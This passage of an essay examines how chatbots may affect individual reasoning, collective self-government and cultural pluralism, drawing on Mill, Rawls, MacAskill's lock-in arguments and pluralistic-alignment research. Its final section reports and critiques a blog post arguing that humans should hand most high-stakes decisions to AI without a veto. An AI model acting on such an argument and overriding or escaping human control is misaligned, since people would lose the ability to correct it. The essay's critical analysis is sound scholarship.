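Marchal and colleagues warn that AI could erode people's cognitive skills, but they also expect it to offer teaching that adapts to each learner and makes specialized knowledge easier to reach. What people learn from machines can last, as it did for the Go players and the participants in the puzzle experiment. But both groups had a score to learn from, so these cases provide little evidence about moral judgement. Practising with AI also doesn't always give people its abilities, as the case of the coached debaters shows.

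AI can also help people escape deception. It has talked some people out of conspiracy theories, but they may be no better at detecting the next falsehood. Similarly, Dellsén's example of the student shows that a tutor can give someone real understanding without teaching her when to doubt the tutor. A chatbot might do more for her judgement if it looked for weaknesses in her argument and left her to decide which ones mattered, because she would practise the skill she needs to evaluate its other answers. People did something similar in the Habermas Machine trials when they criticized the AI's draft statements.

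### Good reasoners in a society that can't steer

People could lose the ability to direct their society together even if chatbots left every user with accurate beliefs and values that were fully their own. Sharma and colleagues note that the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe could occur whether or not individuals are significantly disempowered in their own situations.

For example, parents at a badly run school might each ask a chatbot how to help their own child, and learn which teacher to request and how to explain fractions at home. The advice is sound and the children do better. But the parents stop discussing the school with each other, and few attend the meetings where they might have discovered that they all had the same complaint. The school keeps getting worse, even though every parent has reasoned well and acted on their own values.

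Shared sources can cause a related problem. Imagine 101 people voting on a factual question, each with a 60% chance of being right, independently of the rest. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, by the mathematics of the Condorcet jury theorem. Now suppose everyone asks the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and votes as it suggests. Each person is now more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because everyone makes the same errors.

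Real voters are never fully independent, since they share newspapers and schools, so the example exaggerates the loss. It also assumes that the question has a correct answer. But it shows why Dellsén thinks people owe it to others to think for themselves. He limits this duty to people whom others might consult on the subject, so most of us don't need to form our own view of particle physics. But voters are all consulted on the questions a democracy puts to a vote, so on those questions the duty would apply to every voter.

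Competition could connect individual and collective losses. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous AI. A newspaper whose editors let AI choose the stories might produce more for less money than one whose editors choose for themselves. If the cheaper paper wins, more of what people read will reflect choices that its own editors would not have made. Editors elsewhere may know what is happening and dislike it, but have no job in which they can act on that judgement.

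A society can also keep its collective agency even when its members often defer to others. Voters often follow the advice of a party or union without studying the issues, yet their society can still change course if those organizations argue with one another and lose support when they fail. Researchers therefore can't tell from studies of individual users alone whether a society can still change course. They would also have to study its institutions, for example whether complaints about an AI system reach the people who control it, whether officials can explain and overrule its recommendations, and whether a community that votes to stop using it can do so.

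## Pluralism: why it matters, how it could be lost, and proposals to protect it

A society that wants to change course needs alternatives, and it often finds them among people who already think or live differently. This is one of several reasons to value pluralism, and they don't all favour the same policies.

### Error, fairness and hedging

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion harms even the people who reject it. The opinion may be true or partly true. If it is false, people who never hear anyone defend it forget why their own view is right. He also defended "experiments of living", because nobody can be sure how a way of life will turn out until somebody tries it. On this argument, variety helps a society correct its errors, but only if people with different views learn about one another.

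In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls defended pluralism on grounds of fairness. He argued that people who reason carefully and in good faith will still disagree about religion and the good life, because the evidence is hard to weigh and their experiences differ. A state that enforces one group's answer treats the others unfairly, since it can't justify itself in terms they could reasonably accept. On this view, a community deserves respect even if outsiders learn nothing from it. Rawls was writing about coercion by the state, so his argument applies less directly to a chatbot that people can ignore, but it would apply more strongly if schools and public offices came to depend on the same few chatbots.

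Pluralism also hedges against being wrong about what is good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that a small ruling group is less likely than a large one to include anyone with the correct moral view. If one person in a hundred has it, five rulers picked at random have about a 5% chance of including such a person, while an assembly of 500 has about a 99% chance.

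The minority would still need a way to get some of what it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest moral trade, where one person might agree to recycle if another stops littering. But bargaining also invites threats. For example, someone could threaten to mistreat animals unless the people who care about them pay. A majority can also vote to ban what a minority values most. So variety is a useful hedge only if rules protect minorities.

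### The case for some convergence

Differences in values also make cooperation harder. Traders need a shared idea of what counts as a promise, and towns along a river need a common rule about what they may dump in it. But people can agree on such rules and still want very different things from life, so cooperation requires only limited agreement.

A stronger argument is that some values deserve to disappear. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and the world became less diverse and better. They also describe how the US government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy. The church's president announced a revelation against it in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. In both cases outside pressure changed behaviour, and sincere belief followed later. People who welcome the first change may have doubts about the second,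 so they need a way to decide which values to protect.

Rawls would protect only worldviews whose followers accept fair terms of cooperation with everyone else, which rules out slaveholding. This leaves hard cases, such as a community that treats outsiders fairly but keeps its own daughters out of school. By this standard, a fall in diversity is also not always a loss. If chatbots persuaded people to abandon honour killings, a measure of cultural diversity would fall, but nobody should want to reverse the change.

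### How a loss could become permanent

Earlier convergence often didn't last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that this may change because the causes of past upheaval could disappear. Rulers have always died, failed to fix the next generation's values, and entrusted their plans to institutions that gradually departed from those plans. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would greatly speed up the development of other technology.

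His most detailed mechanism comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In it, a dominant government trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, then gives the AI authority over police and military machines. The government stores copies of the AI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. It also reloads the original from time to time to consult it on what the constitution meant and to check that later versions have kept the same goals.

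Values could also last without a dictator. If people could choose their children's values or design the AI systems that succeed them, each generation might pass on its morality intact. People might alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable, perhaps under social pressure to prove their loyalty. Leaders who never aged could keep power indefinitely. Outside shocks that might disrupt established values would become rarer if one power had no rivals, or if few major technologies were left to invent.

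A regime wouldn't need all this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Ten such steps would last about 10,000 years. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have about a 35% chance of completing all ten. To last forever, it would have to keep reducing its risk of failure quickly enough, and assuming it could do that is a much stronger assumption than assuming it is secure for its first decade.

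An obvious objection is that earlier orthodoxies also looked permanent to the people living under them, yet they changed. MacAskill answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling. The analogy shows that permanence is possible, but not that it is near. His historical examples are mixed. The Albigensian Crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But in the sixteenth century the same region became a stronghold of Protestantism. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass.

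Persecution has sometimes destroyed a tradition for good without making its replacement permanent. That loss is serious for pluralism even if the replacement doesn't last, and it doesn't require AGI. A small language or ritual can vanish when the last people who know it die. In the mathematical lock-in model, a group could also keep an error permanently without anyone enforcing it.

MacAskill's mechanisms, by contrast, depend on technology far more advanced than a chatbot. Today's chatbots have unstable values because companies often revise them. The argument that control could last is therefore conditional on future systems, and the effects of current chatbots provide little evidence for or against it.

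### Would reflection lead to agreement?

Permanence would be less worrying if people first thought hard and arrived at the same good values, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these serve almost any goal. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfying people's desires both want to cure malaria. But if they could redesign human lives, the first might aim for continuous bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, and the second would object.

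They also compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start in the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles even small differences in direction put them far apart. The comparison assumes that reasoning doesn't lead people towards the same conclusions. If good arguments do lead people to agree, as evidence often does in science, more reflection should reduce disagreement.

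Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is more likely if there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, but people might find those facts strange and refuse to act on them. If there are no such facts, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two utilitarians who agreed to maximize happiness would still have to agree on which experiences are best and how to weigh them.

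There is some evidence of convergence. Opinions moved slightly closer together in the Habermas Machine trials, and the World Values Survey has found a broad shift towards secular and self-expression values as societies grow richer. But the trials were short, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the wider trend may depend on an economy that needs educated workers, so it might stop if AI did most of the work.

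### Sealed communities and compulsory openness

Some communities already try to prevent their values from changing. Suppose a religious congregation believes that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old and teaches its children at home. Preserving its beliefs currently takes constant effort. Parents have to vet books and films, find tutors who share their faith, and accept that some of these substitutes are worse than what they replace. Their children may later struggle to find work outside the community.

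AI could remove most of these drawbacks. A tutor program could teach mathematics well without mentioning the age of rocks. Another program could write gripping novels with approved morals, and a third could read a teenager's messages and alert the parents to signs of doubt. Operators can already restrict what a chatbot discusses, so some of this needs no new technology. If AI did most paid work, young people would also need to deal with outsiders less. The parents' caution might be reasonable, because the same technology could make skilled persuasion aimed at their children common in the outside world.

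One hopeful reply, that people would choose openness if they thought about it carefully, may not hold for everyone. A believer may care more about keeping her faith than about believing what a better-informed version of herself would believe. If an AI adviser told her that her faith was mistaken, she could switch to another adviser that disagreed.

A government could instead require every AI system to show its users other views. That rule would impose one culture's ideal of openness on communities that regard steadfast faith as a virtue. Officials would also have to decide which other views to include, and might favour those of the majority. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) warn in *Positive Alignment* that systems meant to help people flourish become paternalistic if they push users towards a narrow set of values. They want people and communities to choose the goals their systems pursue,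 and distinguish guidance that users have authorized from goals that others impose. This distinction works for adults, but a ten-year-old hasn't authorized her AI tutor, whether her parents or the government chose it.

The arguments for pluralism conflict here. Fairness to the parents favours leaving the congregation alone, while Mill's argument favours contact, because isolated groups can't correct one another's mistakes. The congregation is also worth preserving in case it is right about something others have forgotten, but this only helps if outsiders can learn from it. Sealing it off would keep it different from other communities but make its own members more alike.

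A narrower rule would protect people's ability to leave. The tutor could teach the congregation's beliefs but would have to answer truthfully when a child asked what other people think. Older children could consult a different system in private, and adults could cut themselves off as completely as they liked. The US Supreme Court faced a milder version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because he thought the children's wishes mattered too.

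Even this rule isn't neutral, because parents who believe that leaving the faith means damnation will see a private way to leave as a danger to their children. But the rule interferes with them less than compulsory exposure would, and it helps prevent the outcome that is hardest to reverse, in which nobody in the community knows of an alternative.

### Models that represent several viewpoints

AI developers could also try to preserve differing views within a single model. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralism in language models. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. An "Overton" model sets out the main defensible positions. A "steerable" model answers from a specified perspective, such as that of someone who prioritises people with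 limited mobility. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in some population do, for example favouring broad expansion half the time if half the residents do.

A model's answers can be varied and still misrepresent people. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reversed these figures would match the overall 50-50 split but be wrong about both groups. A company could therefore pass a national test of pluralism with a model that misrepresents every minority in the country.

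Research is thinnest on Overton pluralism, in which a model presents several views at once. Of the 70 works in Wu and Bodhwani's survey, 29 specified both a form of pluralism and the people whose views counted. Only four of these tested Overton pluralism, and none tested it separately by country or social group.

There is more evidence that models can adopt a specified perspective. In Daryani and colleagues' study of national values, naming a country more than halved the models' errors. However, a model can reach a group's usual verdict for reasons the group would reject. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain, models gave similarly accurate answers but differed widely in how well their decision processes matched an organization's policy. These models might therefore diverge on unfamiliar cases.

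Newer methods may make it easier to offer several viewpoints. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with others trained for particular communities and used another model to summarize the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce the different perspectives itself. This could bring pluralism to cheap products, but someone still has to decide which views to include. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines an Overton model as one that gives all "reasonable" perspectives, but people disagree about whether the homeschoolers' view of geology, for example, is reasonable.

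Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that users keep more varied values, because readers shown four positions could still mostly choose the first or most fluent-sounding one.

### Asking the public

Developers can also ask the public to help choose a model's defaults. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic then trained a model on the public's version. In tests, it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's version and had similar ability in language and mathematics.

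OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted, deferred or rejected each one after internal review.

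The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. The ranking model had already been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Model Spec. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI chose the prompts and did not ask participants whether the final proposals captured what they meant.

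Both exercises mainly looked for principles that many people share. This can make a common default fairer, but it does little for people with unusual views. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several. The companies also kept the final decision, so participants could influence the norms but had no power to contest the result. That power is an important criterion for deliberately formed norms.

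### Competition among many systems

If people can choose among many AI systems, no single company decides what everyone hears. Laukkonen and colleagues go further, favouring many legitimate centres of oversight and models that communities can customize. An error by one developer or regulator would then affect fewer people, and others could learn from it.

The number of companies is a poor measure of this kind of diversity, because even rival companies' models resemble one another. Wenger and Kenett found this with creativity tests, and Nguyen and Ahmad found it with survey questions. Communities that control their own models have more reason to make them different, but small communities may lack the money and training text to build good systems. Competition for users may also reward flattery, and customization would let the homeschoolers isolate themselves.

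### Measurement, assemblies and standards

The most elaborate of these proposals is the four-tier scheme in *Memetic Capture*. Sahoo applies it to a platform that offers AI companions. Regulators would first measure how much of people's social time the platform takes up, along with other signs of its influence. A citizens' assembly with guaranteed places for cultural minorities would then decide what role companions should play. One community might worry most about emotional dependence, and another about the loss of support from relatives. Regulators would turn the assembly's binding decision into standards, such as a ban on deceptive signs of intimacy. An international body would coordinate standards between countries, so that companies couldn't avoid them by moving.

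The measurements combine four scores: how much culture people produce, how far people control what others see, how much they interact with one another, and how diverse AI output is. The fourth score is

diversity = variety of AI output / variety of human culture

with a maximum of 1. Variety here is Shannon entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally common traditions and 1 bit for two. If a society has four and its AI systems reproduce only two, the score is 0.5. But suppose people then copy the AI and abandon the other two traditions. Human variety also falls to 1 bit, and the score rises to a perfect 1 just as the loss is complete. Sahoo recognizes that the human baseline could shrink and would have the assemblies recalibrate the minimum score. A fixed baseline from before chatbots would be safer, although cultures also change for other reasons.

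The production score has a different flaw. A small community that used AI to write songs in its dying language would score lower even as its culture revived.

The assemblies would act before companies released new types of cultural AI, because Sahoo doubts that people could recognize capture afterwards. They would also renew their decisions every 18 months, but later members would have grown up with the systems they were judging. Sahoo admits that interest groups could take over the assemblies, that officially listing a community's values could freeze them, and that many states lack the capacity to run the scheme. If a community freely chose more AI culture, he would respect that choice but try to keep it reversible.

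Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole, and Sahoo presents his formal results as a proof of concept. One result is that a new type of AI application causes no cultural disempowerment while it awaits approval, but this is true only because companies may not release it during that time. Such delays would also keep useful tools from people, and small developers might find approval harder to afford than large companies would. Regulators could try disclosure rules and independent measurement first, since these would interfere less with what people may use.

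### Letting AI decide

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the much more radical argument that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, because future systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. The pseudonymous blogger wrote this guest post as a visiting scholar at Forethought. It argues that nearly every past society committed grave moral errors that it didn't recognize, so ours probably does too. In the post's view, AI advice wouldn't be enough, because people would reject the advice they most needed. The post compares giving people a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

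Under the proposal, developers would need strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims, reasoned well about philosophy, had stable preferences and were willing to revise their values. The systems would also have to prove themselves on less important decisions first. If there were no objective moral truth, they would act like a parliament in which each moral theory had seats in proportion to its support among people who had reflected fully. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided how to use the rest of the universe.

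Moral skill is hard to check, unlike skill at chess. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers, but they disagree about many of the questions the AI would have to settle. Another suggested safeguard is to require leading models from different companies to agree. Because these models already resemble one another, their agreement could reflect a shared error.

The parliament would hedge between moral theories, but it would depend on a prediction of what people would believe after ideal reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments imply that different methods of reflection could produce different parliaments, so whoever chose the method would have great power over the outcome. Bentham's Bulldog replies that humans can lock in bad values too, and that an early handoff should include a legal way for people to take power back. That would work only if the AI obeyed the law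 and enough people still had the skill and will to use it.
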